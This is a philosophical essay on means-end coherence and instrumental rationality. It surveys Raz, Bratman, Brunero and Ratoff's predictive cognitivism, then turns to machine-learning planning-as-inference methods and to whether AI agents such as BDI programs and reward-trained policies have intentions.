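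A person's ends do not themselves give him reasons. Raz observes in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005) that a man can't create a reason to buy poison by making it his goal to kill someone. Wide-scope requirements were supposed to avoid this result, but Raz thinks they don't if they give us reasons. Suppose the man has a reason either to give up his end or to buy the poison. Buying the poison would comply with this reason, so he has some reason to buy it, even though he has much better reasons to give up the murder.

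This argument assumes that a reason to do one of two things is a reason to do each of them. On that assumption, if a reason to post a letter were also a reason to post it or burn it, it would be a reason to burn it. Raz therefore has to deny that a reason to post the letter is a reason to post it or burn it, and he does. Someone who thinks it is can resist his argument by rejecting the assumption.

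Bratman's later answer is that we have reason to govern our own lives. In *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance* (2009), he argues that this normally gives us a reason to conform to the norms of planning in the particular case. A person governs himself on some matter only if there is a place where he stands on it, a phrase Bratman takes from Harry Frankfurt. If the traveller intends to take the trip but doesn't intend to buy the ticket, there is no place where he stands on the trip. If self-governance is worth having, he has a reason to be coherent in this case, not just a reason to be coherent in general.

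Bratman says "normally" because he thinks the reason lapses for people who can't revise their ends, like the ruler who can't give up his ambition. On his view, they can't govern themselves in that matter.

Brunero replies by adapting a case from Setiya. A man can't get rid of his intention to smoke or his belief that he must buy cigarettes to do so. If he decided to stop, someone who wants him to keep smoking would make that decision ineffective. He never decides to stop, so nobody interferes. He couldn't have carried out a decision to stop, but he still seems to be running his own life. If so, he has the reason that Bratman describes, and he can comply with it only by intending to buy cigarettes.

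Millgram objects that many people care less about governing themselves than Bratman supposes, since they have children, take jobs with capricious bosses, and rearrange their plans by phone from minute to minute. A battalion commander who carries out other people's orders can also plan incoherently, and his failure is surely the same as that of someone in charge of her own life who does so. Millgram also warns that it would be circular to argue that we should be coherent because coherence is a means to our end of self-government, since that argument relies on the demand it is supposed to justify. He suggests that Bratman should instead treat coherence as a precondition for there being any fact about where a person stands.

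Self-governance may also give us too many reasons. A woman torn between two careers hasn't settled where she stands, but that alone doesn't make her irrational.

Way proposes a more modest reason, which is that incoherence wastes effort. Someone who intends an end keeps track of her progress and stays ready to take steps towards it, and these efforts are wasted if she doesn't intend a means that she needs. The waste occurs on each occasion, however good or bad the end is, but it may be small. Raz makes a point against Wallace's cognitivism that also bears on Way's view. People who try to do the impossible can waste a great deal of effort on it, but the means-end incoherent person's "saving grace" in this respect is that he doesn't intend to take the necessary steps.

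Being incoherent can even benefit someone. In an example of Brunero's that Lee discusses, Professor Henri Liable is bad at administrative work, so his head of department has given most of it to other people. Liable plans to get his new course certified and knows that he will have to contact some administrators, but he doesn't intend to contact them. The head can tell what people intend and appreciates that Liable has the plan. Because Liable doesn't intend to act on it, he is also less likely to be given more work. If there is always some reason to be coherent, Liable seems to have a better reason not to be. The fact that incoherence wastes a little attention couldn't show that he is *required* to be coherent.

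Alex Worsnip thinks the reasons for coherence concern how we deliberate. On his view, a person working out what to do has reason to treat incoherent combinations as off-limits, so the traveller shouldn't even consider going to New York without intending to buy the ticket he needs. Worsnip therefore doesn't have to find some benefit in each case of coherence, and Liable's advantages are irrelevant. But to explain why we should deliberate in this way, he says only that it is fitting, and someone who doubted that there was reason to be coherent may doubt this as well.

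### Doing without the reason

Raz thinks we can explain what is wrong with the traveller without finding such a reason. He describes the fault as an "executive defect", a failure in the person's capacity to act effectively. It is a defect even when its results are good, just as poor eyesight is a defect even when it keeps someone from seeing something upsetting.

Raz holds that only worthwhile ends give us reason to take the means to them, and that they do so whether or not anyone has adopted them. A mother who cares only about her career has reason to buy food for her two-year-old, although feeding the child isn't among her ends. Wallace (2005), in *Comment on Raz*, says that the position leaves us with reasons to do what would help us reach worthwhile ends, together with certain virtues of agency.

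Raz also doubts that failing to take the means is a distinctive kind of fault. Suppose a lecturer believes that he ought to care about his teaching but doesn't. He is weak-willed about his ends. If he does care, but doesn't write the comments on essays that he thinks good teaching requires, he shows the same weakness about means. The example supports Raz's doubt about failures caused by weakness of will, but it doesn't fit the traveller who thinks he has already decided about his ticket. He isn't weak-willed, but he can still be means-end incoherent.

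It is also unclear whether a defect explains enough. When we tell someone that he intends to take the trip but not to buy the ticket, we are asking him to change something, and he will usually feel some pressure to do so. Kolodny's explanation of this pressure is that when we call people irrational, we are pointing out what they *already think* they have reason to do. On this view, the demand seems to have an authority of its own because each person recognizes in it his own judgment about his reasons.

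But someone can be incoherent without having any such judgment, or any single attitude they ought not to have. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a shopper can take either of two equally good cans of beans. Suppose she intends to take the left one and knows that she will get it only if she now intends to reach left, but she doesn't intend to reach left. Her belief is true. She was free to choose the left can but didn't have to, so it isn't obvious that she ought to reach for it.

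A defender of Kolodny can say that the *combination* is always worse than some alternative. Since the shopper doesn't intend to reach left, she ought to believe she doesn't, and so ought to conclude she won't get that can. Then there is no point in intending to get it, and every intention has some downside. This argument assumes that people ought to know what they don't intend, the same assumption that caused trouble for the cognitivists.

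Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, is sceptical for another reason. Someone may knock before entering a friend's room because knocking is what respecting her privacy amounts to, not as a means of causing her privacy to be respected. Sylvan thinks philosophers have mistaken much reasoning of this kind for means-end reasoning. That may be so, but it would still be incoherent to intend to respect her privacy, believe that one will do so only if one now intends to knock, and not intend to knock.

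Finlay goes further than any of these sceptics in arguing that nobody can violate the supposed norm. A genuine norm of reason, he says, must be one that people can break and can reasonably be expected to follow. He thinks every version of the instrumental norm fails one of these tests. A norm that requires us to take the means to whatever we *desire* is unreasonable, since we may desire things that we shouldn't pursue. We can't break a norm that requires us to intend the means to whatever we *intend*, because to intend an end is to intend to do what will bring it about. As long as a person believes that only buying a ticket will get him to New York, in aiming to do what will get him there he is aiming to buy one.

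On this view, someone who seems to violate the demand has actually changed his mind. Suppose a smoker resolves never to smoke again after midnight and then lights a cigarette at one o'clock. Finlay can't imagine that the smoker still has the same end. He may have replaced it with a new one ("this will be the last"), or he may be telling himself it is still before midnight in another time zone.

This is plausible for the smoker, who knows what he is doing, but less plausible for the traveller who misremembers. The traveller hasn't dropped his end, since he is packing his bag and telling his sister when to expect him. He lacks the intention to buy a ticket only because he thinks he already has that intention. Finlay suggests that losing track of an intention may be a failure of memory, and so a theoretical failure. That might explain how the traveller came to have these attitudes, but they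 are still the ones the norm forbids.

### Guaranteed failure

On Brunero's 2020 account, means-end incoherence guarantees that a belief or an intention will miss its aim. He keeps the parallel between belief and intention but gives up the search for a reason to be coherent. He takes these aims to be "job descriptions" of what beliefs and intentions do in a person's mental life. Missing an aim is not, in itself, a failure to respond to a reason. On his view, we feel pressure to be coherent because an intention, unlike a wish, is the kind of state that produces this pressure. He also drops the word "coordinated" from Bratman's account, so that intention aims only at effective control of action. Its aim then doesn't involve the person's other intentions, just as belief's aim doesn't involve the person's other beliefs.

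Lee replies in the journal *Organon F* that this doesn't explain why we can justifiably *criticise* the traveller. If we call him irrational, he can ask us to justify the charge, and on Brunero's account he could apparently answer that he has no reason to be coherent. Lee thinks this answer is no defence. The step from "I shall visit Venice" and "buying a ticket is necessary" to "I shall buy a ticket" is valid, because if a ticket is necessary, he can't carry out his intention to visit Venice without carrying out the intention to buy one. Someone who breaks a valid rule of reasoning is open to criticism, and this gives every rational agent a reason to follow it. Even Professor Liable has this reason, since he couldn't defend himself to his head of department by explaining how his incoherence benefits him.

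That shows that Liable would be unwise to explain himself to his head of department, but not that he has no good reason to stay as he is. Deriving a reason from criticism is also open to doubt, since etiquette gives a reason to be polite only to people who care about avoiding a charge of rudeness. Lee answers that rational requirements, unlike etiquette, apply to all rational beings. But Brunero can agree that they apply to everyone as standards and still ask why everyone has a reason to meet them. He and Lee largely agree that the problem in the traveller's case is an intention that can't succeed without another, missing one. Neither derives this from the norms of belief, so we can accept the practical account before they settle whether the requirement gives anyone a reason.

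The applicant to two law schools knows that he will miss at least one of his two goals, but he isn't irrational to have both. He would be irrational if he *intended* to get into both schools. Something he is aiming at is bound to fail in either case, so guaranteed failure can't explain the difference. Bratman can explain it, because people build further plans, such as renting a flat near the school, on what they intend, and don't build them in the same way on a goal they may have to give up. This is a reason to keep the word that Brunero drops, at least when we want to explain why intentions must be consistent. Brunero's simpler account is enough for the missing reference letter.

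## Could deciding what to do be a way of predicting what you will do?

Practical accounts add norms of intention to the norms of belief, whereas Ratoff tries to manage with beliefs alone. On his radical cognitivism, someone deciding what to do is trying to predict what she will do, and her reasons for acting are evidence about how she will act. He accepts that intentions and desires exist, but he thinks they are nothing over and above cognitive states.

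### The burrito

At midday, a woman forms the intention to eat a burrito for lunch. Ratoff's first version of the theory describes what happens next as a series of inferences from effects to causes:

```
1. I will eat a burrito.
2. The likeliest cause of that is that I walk to the food truck,
   buy a burrito and bite into it. So I will do those things.
3. The likeliest cause of my doing them is that my muscles
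   contract in a certain sequence. So they will contract that way.
```

The last step is unconscious and ends in a prediction that makes her muscles contract. She walks to the truck, and her first prediction comes true. Ratoff compares this with perception, in which the brain explains what reaches the senses by inferring its cause. The woman treats her lunch as something she has already observed and works out how it came about.

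She bases the first prediction on a lifetime of evidence that she pursues certain outcomes for their own sake, such as her own well-being, and she can see that lunch would promote one of them. Similarly, someone might predict that he will retire one day because retirement brings leisure and he tends to do what brings leisure.

Ratoff also has to explain why this prediction would lead her to plan. Suppose she believes that she will eat a burrito only if she starts planning now how to get one. To keep her beliefs coherent, she has to start planning, give up the prediction that she will eat one, or give up the belief that she needs to start planning now. Ratoff assumes that her evidence that she will eat one is better than any evidence that she won't start planning. In that case, starting to plan is the smallest change that keeps her beliefs coherent.

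This gives Ratoff an answer to Brunero's objection that, under norms of evidence, the traveller should conclude that he isn't going. But the answer works only for people with a good record of doing what they intend. A man who has tried and failed ten times to give up smoking has excellent evidence that he will fail again. By the same reasoning, he should stop predicting that he will give up, and on Ratoff's view he would then no longer intend to.

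### The scientist, the joke and the seer

Suppose a scientist is making your arm twitch by stimulating its muscles. You see another jolt coming and predict that the muscles will contract. If such a prediction were enough to move muscles, it would move your arm, and you would be moving it intentionally. Ratoff therefore borrows Harman's idea of beliefs that refer to themselves. On this view, only the prediction that your muscles will contract *because of this very prediction* moves them. You don't predict that here, because you think the scientist will cause the movement.

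The theory must also separate what people intend from what they merely foresee. A guest at a party decides to tell a risqué joke, knowing that it will amuse everyone except her prudish host. She intends to tell the joke but merely foresees that she will offend him. Harman separates the two by the kind of reasoning behind them, but Ratoff can't do this because on his view all beliefs about what one will do rest on evidence.

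Self-reference gives the right result for the joke, but Parfit's insomniac showed that it isn't enough in general. Ratoff discusses a similar case of Bratman's, an actor who is convinced that this very conviction will make him stumble over his lines. Ratoff points out that the actor doesn't have to plan how to stumble, whereas an intention puts a person under pressure to plan. He therefore includes this pressure in the belief. To intend to tell a joke is to believe that one will tell it intentionally, because this very belief makes it rationally necessary to work out how. (Ratoff exempts commands to muscles, which nobody plans.)

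The definition includes "intentionally" because an intention can cause the intended result without being carried out. Suppose a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man's intention to kill led to the death, though not in the way he planned. Ratoff avoids circularity by explaining a plan as a set of inferences about causes, without mentioning intentions.

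Ratoff discusses a surprising consequence of the definition. Suppose a seer you know to be reliable tells you that you will intentionally kill your father because of a belief you are about to form on hearing this. If you believe the seer, your belief has exactly the content of an intention, but a prophecy could at most lead you to expect the killing.

Ratoff replies that you can't rationally believe the seer, because you know that you do things only as ends or as means to your ends. Nobody kills his father as an end, and you didn't arrive at the killing by working out how to achieve some other end. This reply depends on the prediction being horrible. Ratoff counts a person's own interests among the things people do pursue as ends. So the seer could tell you that you will spend tomorrow evening looking after your health as an end, and that you will do so because of the belief you are about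 to form. Nothing in your past behavior counts against this. If you believed the seer, you would now intend to spend the evening that way, although you hadn't considered whether to.

Equally good means are another difficulty. Suppose a shopper can reach for either of two identical cans of beans. If her evidence supports "I will take the left one" no better than "I will take the right one", she ought to believe neither, and her reasoning stops there, whereas real shoppers just pick a can. Ratoff suggests in a footnote that such ties never occur, because something always makes one action slightly more likely. But if habit makes it 51 per cent likely that she will take the left can, she should be only 51 per cent confident that she will, which falls well short of believing it.

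### Active inference

Ratoff's theory resembles an influential one in neuroscience. According to Karl Friston, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce its prediction errors. It can do this by correcting a prediction, as in perception, or by moving the body so that the prediction comes true. Friston has concluded that "value is evidence". Ratoff thinks Friston's theory, taken at face value, implies radical cognitivism, and *How should predictive processors conceive of practical reason?* argues that the theory is committed to it. The philosopher Andy Clark, who has done much to develop the theory, disagrees.

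"Active inference" is the part of Friston's theory that concerns action. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, set out its mathematics. An agent gives each plan a score, called its expected free energy, and favours plans with low scores:

```
expected free energy = risk + ambiguity − novelty
```

Risk measures how far the outcomes the agent expects from the plan differ from those it prefers. Ambiguity measures how uncertain its observations would be along the way, and novelty measures how much it would learn about how its surroundings work. So a good plan leads to preferred outcomes and also gathers information. One test environment is a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a cue elsewhere that reveals which arm. A planner that values information has a reason to visit the cue first.

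Nuijten and colleagues show that an agent can arrive at this ranking by the same kind of approximate Bayesian inference it uses to perceive and learn. This seems to help the radical cognitivist. But besides the model that predicts what will happen, the inference requires a "preference prior", a probability distribution over future states that assigns high probabilities to the states the agent wants. The paper describes it as a set of prior beliefs about desired states.

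The preference prior has the mathematical form of a belief but the direction of fit of a desire or an intention. Suppose the traveller's predictive model gives him a 10 per cent chance of being in New York tonight if he does nothing, while his preference prior gives New York 99 per cent. If both numbers were his beliefs about where he will be, he would be contradicting himself, but he isn't. The evidence against his being there gives him no reason to lower the 99 per cent. Instead, he looks for a plan that raises the 10 per cent.

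### Conditioning on success

Machine-learning researchers have built programs that choose actions in much the way Ratoff describes. In "planning as inference", a program assumes that the goal has been reached and infers which action probably led to it. By Bayes' rule:

```
P(action | goal) ∝ P(action) × P(goal | action)
```

The first term on the right is the probability of the action beforehand, and the second is the probability of the goal given the action. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so one multiplies the two terms for each action and then divides each product by the sum of the products.

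The standard introduction is Levine (2018), *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. Levine adds a yes-or-no variable to every time step. A "yes" means roughly "this step was optimal" and is more probable the higher the reward. The program sets all these variables to "yes" and infers the actions from them. If every action has a fixed result, the most probable course of action is the one with the highest total reward, as in ordinary planning.

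In a simpler method, researchers train a neural network such as the Decision Transformer on many recorded sequences of situations, actions and scores, so that it learns to predict the next action from the situation and the final score. To make it act well, they enter a high score as if it had already been achieved and carry out the actions it predicts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a much smaller, simpler network does about as well on most standard tests of simulated movement, so conditioning on the score seems to matter more than the type of network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that fine-tuning language models on human preferences can be viewed as large-scale conditioning on preferred outcomes.

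Conditioning on success can go wrong even when all the probabilities are correct. Suppose the traveller has a 90 per cent chance of reaching New York on time if he flies and a 60 per cent chance if he takes the bus. He usually takes the bus, so beforehand there is only a 20 per cent chance that he will fly.

| | Expected beforehand | Arrives on time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fly | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
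| B: bus | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Total | | | 0.66 |

If the traveller arrives on time, the probability that he flew is 0.18/0.66, or about 27 per cent. A program that chose the most likely explanation of success would take the bus every time, and one that chose at random with these probabilities would fly about a quarter of the time. The calculation is correct, and a friend who hears only that the traveller arrived on time should guess that he came by bus. But the traveller wants to know how to get there on time, and how often he has taken the bus before is irrelevant to that.

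Ratoff could reply that the 20 per cent leaves out some of the evidence. If the traveller knows that flying is more reliable and that he tends to choose the more reliable means, he should expect to fly. Raising the 20 per cent to 95 would raise the answer to about 97. This reply is fair because Ratoff's theory lets people reason from this kind of self-knowledge. But the prediction is right only because the traveller already tends to choose well, and a theory of deciding should explain how he does that. A traveller with a record of choosing badly would correctly predict another bad choice, and on this view there would be nothing wrong with his reasoning.

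Levine avoids the problem by treating all actions as equally probable beforehand. The traveller would then fly with probability 0.9/1.5, or 60 per cent. Levine notes that this assumption loses no mathematical generality, since any differences between the actions can be put into the rewards. But anyone who knew the traveller would not think him equally likely to fly and to take the bus, so P(action) is no longer a belief about what he will do. To fly every time, he also needs a rule of taking the action with the highest P(goal | action), and that rule does not use P(action).

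### Lucky outcomes

Suppose that a safe act always pays 1, while a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise pays nothing. The gamble pays 0.5 on average, half as much as the safe act. But a program that conditions on a payoff of 10 always gambles, because only the gamble ever pays 10. This holds however rarely people gambled in the records, as long as someone gambled and won. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* puts it, conditioning on a high score favours actions whose best results are very good over actions that are good on average.

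Conditioning on a lower payoff works here, since a target of 1 always leads to the safe act. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game where this doesn't work. One action always pays 1, and another sometimes pays 1 but loses 2.5 on average. In the records, a third of the rounds that paid 1 came from the second action. A network that conditions on a payoff of 1 therefore chooses that action a third of the time and loses 0.17 per round on average. More data doesn't help, because the rounds that paid 1 leave out all the times when the same gamble failed.

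Paster and colleagues prove that conditioning on a goal can reliably bring it about only if learning that the goal was reached reveals nothing more about how the world responded to the actions. A high score usually breaks this condition because it suggests that the player was lucky. Their remedy, ESPER, sorts the records into groups so that a record's group carries no information about luck, then replaces each score with its group's average. In the example with the safe act and the gamble, the gambles would form a group averaging 0.5, and nobody could ask for 10 because no group averages that much.

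On scales where 1.0 is the best possible average score, ESPER averaged 1.0 on a gambling task, 0.99 at Connect Four and 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048. Conditioning on the actual score gave averages of −0.02, 0.8 and 0.57.

Levine had found the same fault in the version with optimality variables, which weights each outcome by the exponential of its reward. The gamble gets a weight of 0.05 × e¹⁰ + 0.95, or about 1,102, and the safe act gets e, or about 2.7, so the program gambles 99.8 per cent of the time. When it assumes that things went well, it revises its probabilities for the world as well as for its own actions, so it chooses as if it had some control over whether the gamble pays off.

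Levine's remedy is to keep the probabilities for the world fixed and let only the choice of actions vary, which means averaging the rewards before taking the exponential. The weights become e⁰·⁵ for the gamble and e for the safe act, so the program chooses the safe act 62 per cent of the time. It still gambles often because the method also gives some weight to randomness. If all the payoffs were ten times larger, it would choose the safe act more than 99 per cent of the time.

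Ratoff's theory partly avoids this mistake. The woman who wants lunch begins with a prediction that her evidence supports, not just an outcome that she would like, and nobody has good evidence that they will win a gamble with a 5 per cent chance. But people can sensibly pursue goals that they don't predict they will reach, as the applicant to two law schools does, and then Ratoff's backward inference has no prediction to start from.

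### One's own actions as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a different mistake. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert has been told which box has the prize, and always opens that one. A network learns from records of the expert that leave out what the expert was told. It correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

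Now the network has to choose a box itself. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks one at random. But in the records the opened box always held the prize, so the network now predicts with certainty that it will find the prize. The right answer is 50 per cent:

```
P(prize | box 1 opened)       = 1
P(prize | do(box 1 opened))   = 1/2
```

The "do" marks the action as an intervention, which means that someone or something set it without regard to its usual causes. Opening box 1 is evidence about where the prize was beforehand when the expert does it, but not when the network does it at random. Ortega and colleagues conclude that an agent should learn from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it took them.

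They also simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm paid out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. A simulated expert chose the best arm 60 per cent of the time, and a program imitated this expert for twenty rounds without knowing which arm was best. When the program treated its past choices as evidence, it tended to repeat them, and in two of three runs it mostly played a wrong arm. When it treated them as interventions, it tried more arms early on and was mostly playing the best one by the end of each run.

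Something similar can happen when a language model writes text. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, imagine a model that has to name the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The model then predicts what comes next in a text that names Maxwell as the author. In its training data, people who named a paper's author usually knew who it was, so the model continues as though its guess were established fact. Ortega and colleagues note that the effect is small when the model's other information makes the answer clear.

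People could make this mistake too. Most people who arrange to see a heart specialist may have something wrong with their hearts, so a man who hears that his neighbour has an appointment can reasonably worry about her. But if she made the appointment only because her employer pays for a check-up, it would be silly for *her* to treat it as a reason to worry.

A radical cognitivist can explain this in terms of beliefs alone. The neighbour knows why she made the appointment, and once she takes that into account, she learns nothing more about her heart from having made it. The mathematics supports this explanation, because treating the action as evidence and treating it as an intervention would give the same answer if the network were also given what the expert knew. And when people don't know what led them to act, they can still have beliefs about what their actions cause. This is therefore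 the easiest repair for Ratoff to accept. However, it means that an agent should assess an action by its effects and set aside what made the action likely, even though a prediction would use that evidence.

### What later work has changed

Douglas and colleagues found another way correct predictions lead to bad choices. In their card game, a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with hearts wins half the time, and everything else loses. The best first move is diamonds. But if a program learns from players who choose at random, two-thirds of the winners in its data started with hearts, because few players who started with diamonds chose diamonds twice more. The program therefore favors hearts, which is the right first move for someone who will play the rest of the game at random, even though the program would follow a first diamond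 with two more.

They prove that the problem disappears if one repeatedly conditions the program on success and retrains it on its own successful games. In the traveller's case, each round multiplies the odds of flying by 0.9/0.6, so his chance of flying rises from 20 per cent to 27 per cent after one round and about 94 per cent after ten. In an experiment, the program played noughts and crosses against an opponent who moved at random. With a win scored as 1 and a draw as a half, two rounds of retraining raised the program's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first.

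*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) helps explain why the two worked examples fail so differently. The traveller conditions on arriving on time, which is also his goal, so one round of conditioning helps him slightly, raising his chance of arriving on time from 66 to 68 per cent. The gambler conditions on a payoff of 10 but cares about the average payoff. According to the paper, failures due to luck come from this kind of mismatch between the condition and the goal. When the two match, conditioning on success is a cautious improvement, and its main fault is that it can be too cautious.

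Other researchers have changed the inference itself. In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) compare the kinds of inference previously used for planning and show that none is exactly right when actions have uncertain results. Planning corresponds to a distinct kind of inference, which finds the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that gives the best results while the world's probabilities stay fixed. In *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, Tolpin (2026) infers policies directly, making a policy more probable the higher its *average* reward. This method does not assume that a good outcome has happened, so it gives lucky outcomes no extra weight.

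Other work instead gives agents more beliefs about themselves. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines versions of AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent, that predict their own actions in the same way they predict their observations. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) have a "self-model", which predicts their next action, and an "environment model", which predicts what they will observe after it. Such agents can also take into account that others are predicting them. Because the two models are separate, an agent can have beliefs about its future actions without relying on those beliefs to judge what the actions would achieve.

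### Do the repairs use only beliefs?

The repaired methods still rely heavily on beliefs. Any agent that plans needs to know what each action would lead to, and inference is a good way to find out. But each method also needs something that determines which outcomes to favour. In Levine's and Tolpin's versions this is a reward, in active inference it is the preference prior, and in Douglas's retraining it is the decision to keep only the successful games. None of these describes what will happen. If someone doubled the reward for arriving on time, the program would choose differently even though it had learned nothing new about planes or buses.

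A radical cognitivist might object that all of this is still inference, as the papers' titles suggest. The same algorithms can indeed revise beliefs and choose policies, but a calculation can have the form of an inference even if some of its inputs are not beliefs. Tolpin, for example, interprets a large difference in reward between two policies as a strong preference for one of them, and calls the resulting probabilities uncertainty about preferences.

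A better reply for Ratoff is that the reward could be a summary of evidence. People learn what they pursue by seeing what they have pursued, so a preference for arriving on time might just be the belief that one usually tries to arrive on time. An agent that had finished Douglas's retraining would fit Ratoff's theory quite well. It would predict that it will take the best action and then take it, and conditioning on success would no longer change its prediction.

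But an agent with a bad habit can fit the theory equally well. If the traveller is certain that he will take the bus, then P(fly) is zero, and multiplying it by 0.9 still gives zero. Conditioning on success doesn't change his prediction, and neither does any amount of retraining. (The proof by Douglas and colleagues assumes that every action starts with a nonzero probability.) He predicts every time that he will take the bus, and he is right. If he also knows that flying is more reliable, then all his beliefs are true and consistent, and his mistake is choosing the worse way to get to New York on time.

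## Do AI systems have intentions like ours?

Means-end coherence applies only to someone who intends an end. If a planning program has no state that counts as an intention, it can choose badly without being means-end incoherent, and cognitivists and their opponents have nothing to disagree about in its case. The human debate takes the following for granted:

- An intention differs from a desire and from a mere expectation. Even philosophers who identify it with a belief usually give that belief a special role in causing action.
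- It settles a question, so the person can stop deliberating.
- It persists until she carries it out or has cause to reconsider.
- It has to fit with her other intentions, and she has to fill it in with means.
- She usually knows what she intends without observing her own behaviour.
- It is useful to her because she has too little time and attention to work everything out at the moment of acting.

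Most of this list comes from the planning theory, and Bratman discusses persistence further in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992). Suppose a woman has decided to go to the theatre rather than a concert, and finds on arriving that the tickets cost more than she expected. If she reconsidered, she might choose the concert. But reconsidering takes time and may upset other plans she has built around the evening, so it may not be worth the trouble. People rarely calculate this and rely instead on habits about when to reconsider. So it can be reasonable for her to carry out a plan she would have dropped on reflection. If she merely wanted to see the play, she would have no such reason to ignore the concert.

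### Programs with a list of intentions

Computer scientists used Bratman's theory to design software. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), defined intention in terms of other attitudes. Roughly, an agent with an intention has chosen a goal and keeps it until it believes it has achieved the goal or never will. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff instead made intention a third basic attitude, alongside belief and desire, in what they called a belief-desire-intention architecture.

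Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, illustrate the design with Phil, a member of the US House of Representatives who believes he can stand for the House again, run for the Senate or retire. The program represents each way the world might be as a tree, with a branch for each course of action, and prunes the trees twice. The first pruning removes retirement, which Phil doesn't seriously consider, and leaves his goals. He values a Senate seat at 300, his House seat at 200 and a lost Senate race at 100. The second pruning keeps the branches with the best expected payoff, which become his intentions.

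Rao and Georgeff add the condition that Phil can intend an option only if it is among his goals and he believes it is open to him. This resembles Wallace's premise that people believe that what they intend is possible. The condition is weaker than the strong belief thesis, because Phil's beliefs still leave the other branches open, so he can intend to run without believing that he will. Rao and Georgeff also say that the condition can be relaxed, so a designer can choose whether to impose on a system a requirement that philosophers dispute for human minds.

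These programs can satisfy the whole checklist if "knows what she intends" just means that the program can look up its own list of intentions. But a programmer could also build a copy of the traveller who misremembers. Its database of beliefs would contain "I intend to buy a ticket", but buying a ticket would not be on its list of intentions. A check for inconsistent beliefs would find nothing wrong, whereas a check that the list included the means to each end would find the gap. For the first check to catch every gap that the second does, the programmer would have to guarantee that the program's beliefs about its intentions always matched the list, and that guarantee is itself a rule about intentions.

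Bratman suggests that the standard of rationality suited to such a planner may differ from ours. He discusses Edward McClennen's version of a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon, and a machine confirms that you are able to go through with it. The toxin would make you ill for a while. You will have the money by morning, so by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink. If you foresee this, it is hard to see how you could form the intention. McClennen recommends being the sort of person who sticks to such plans, because such a person gets the million.

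Bratman rejects this advice for people who reflect on their reasons, since anyone who drank the toxin only because her policy was a good one would be worshipping the policy. A designer doesn't have this problem, because she can build in whatever strategy works best in the long run without requiring the program to justify both the strategy and the drink. So a program that drinks the toxin might be well designed, even though a person who drank it would be irrational. Bratman offers this only as a conjecture, and it seems to depend on the program not reflecting on its reasons. An AI agent that could assess its own strategies would be in much the same position as the person.

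### Policies trained by reward

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The result is a policy, often a neural network that takes in the current situation and outputs an action. Nobody gives it a list of intentions, and training might or might not produce something like a plan inside the network. A robot may keep heading for its charging station only because the network outputs "forward" at every step. In that case the robot hasn't decided anything in advance, and it doesn't need to, because most of the demanding computation took place in training.

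One can still ask what such a system is acting *for*. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define this without looking for a stored plan. An agent intended to cause an outcome if guaranteeing the outcome under some other action would have made that action just as good for the agent. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and knows that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the garage is worth 20 to him and the insurance pays 50:

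```
Burn the garage:                                   50 − 20 = 30
Don't burn it, but the insurance pays anyway:      50   (at least 30)
Don't burn it, but the car is destroyed anyway:     0   (less than 30)
```

If the insurance would pay anyway, Bob would rather leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car would be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy it. In general, with π for the policy the agent follows, π′ for an alternative and U for utility, the condition is:

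```
E[U under π]  ≤  E[U under π′, with outcomes Y fixed as π would make them]
```

Y can contain several outcomes, but no more than the condition needs. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her taxes, and wouldn't give for any one of these reasons alone. Keeping her money would be as good as giving it only if all three outcomes were fixed, so she intends all three. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but the condition holds without fixing that outcome, so she didn't intend it. The full definition fixes outcomes only in the circumstances where the agent intends them. If a user falls asleep with a video app running, the app's recommender doesn't intend him to keep watching, because he would have "watched" whatever it recommended.

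Testing for this kind of intention requires knowing the agent's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version in which they fix the outcome in the agent's surroundings and see whether the agent acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent would act optimally after any such change and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

They apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin right in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not, on its own, its reason for acting. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

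GPT-4, a language model, also passed the test in several conversations. It told a user who feared a heart attack to call for help and not to treat himself, but when the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised him to chew an aspirin. It had therefore intended him to get medical help, according to the test. Ward and colleagues also told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It kept hinting if the user said "apple" but stopped if he mentioned a banana himself. When the researchers told it that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", it first steered him towards "monkey" and then moved on, so the test also identifies instrumental subgoals.

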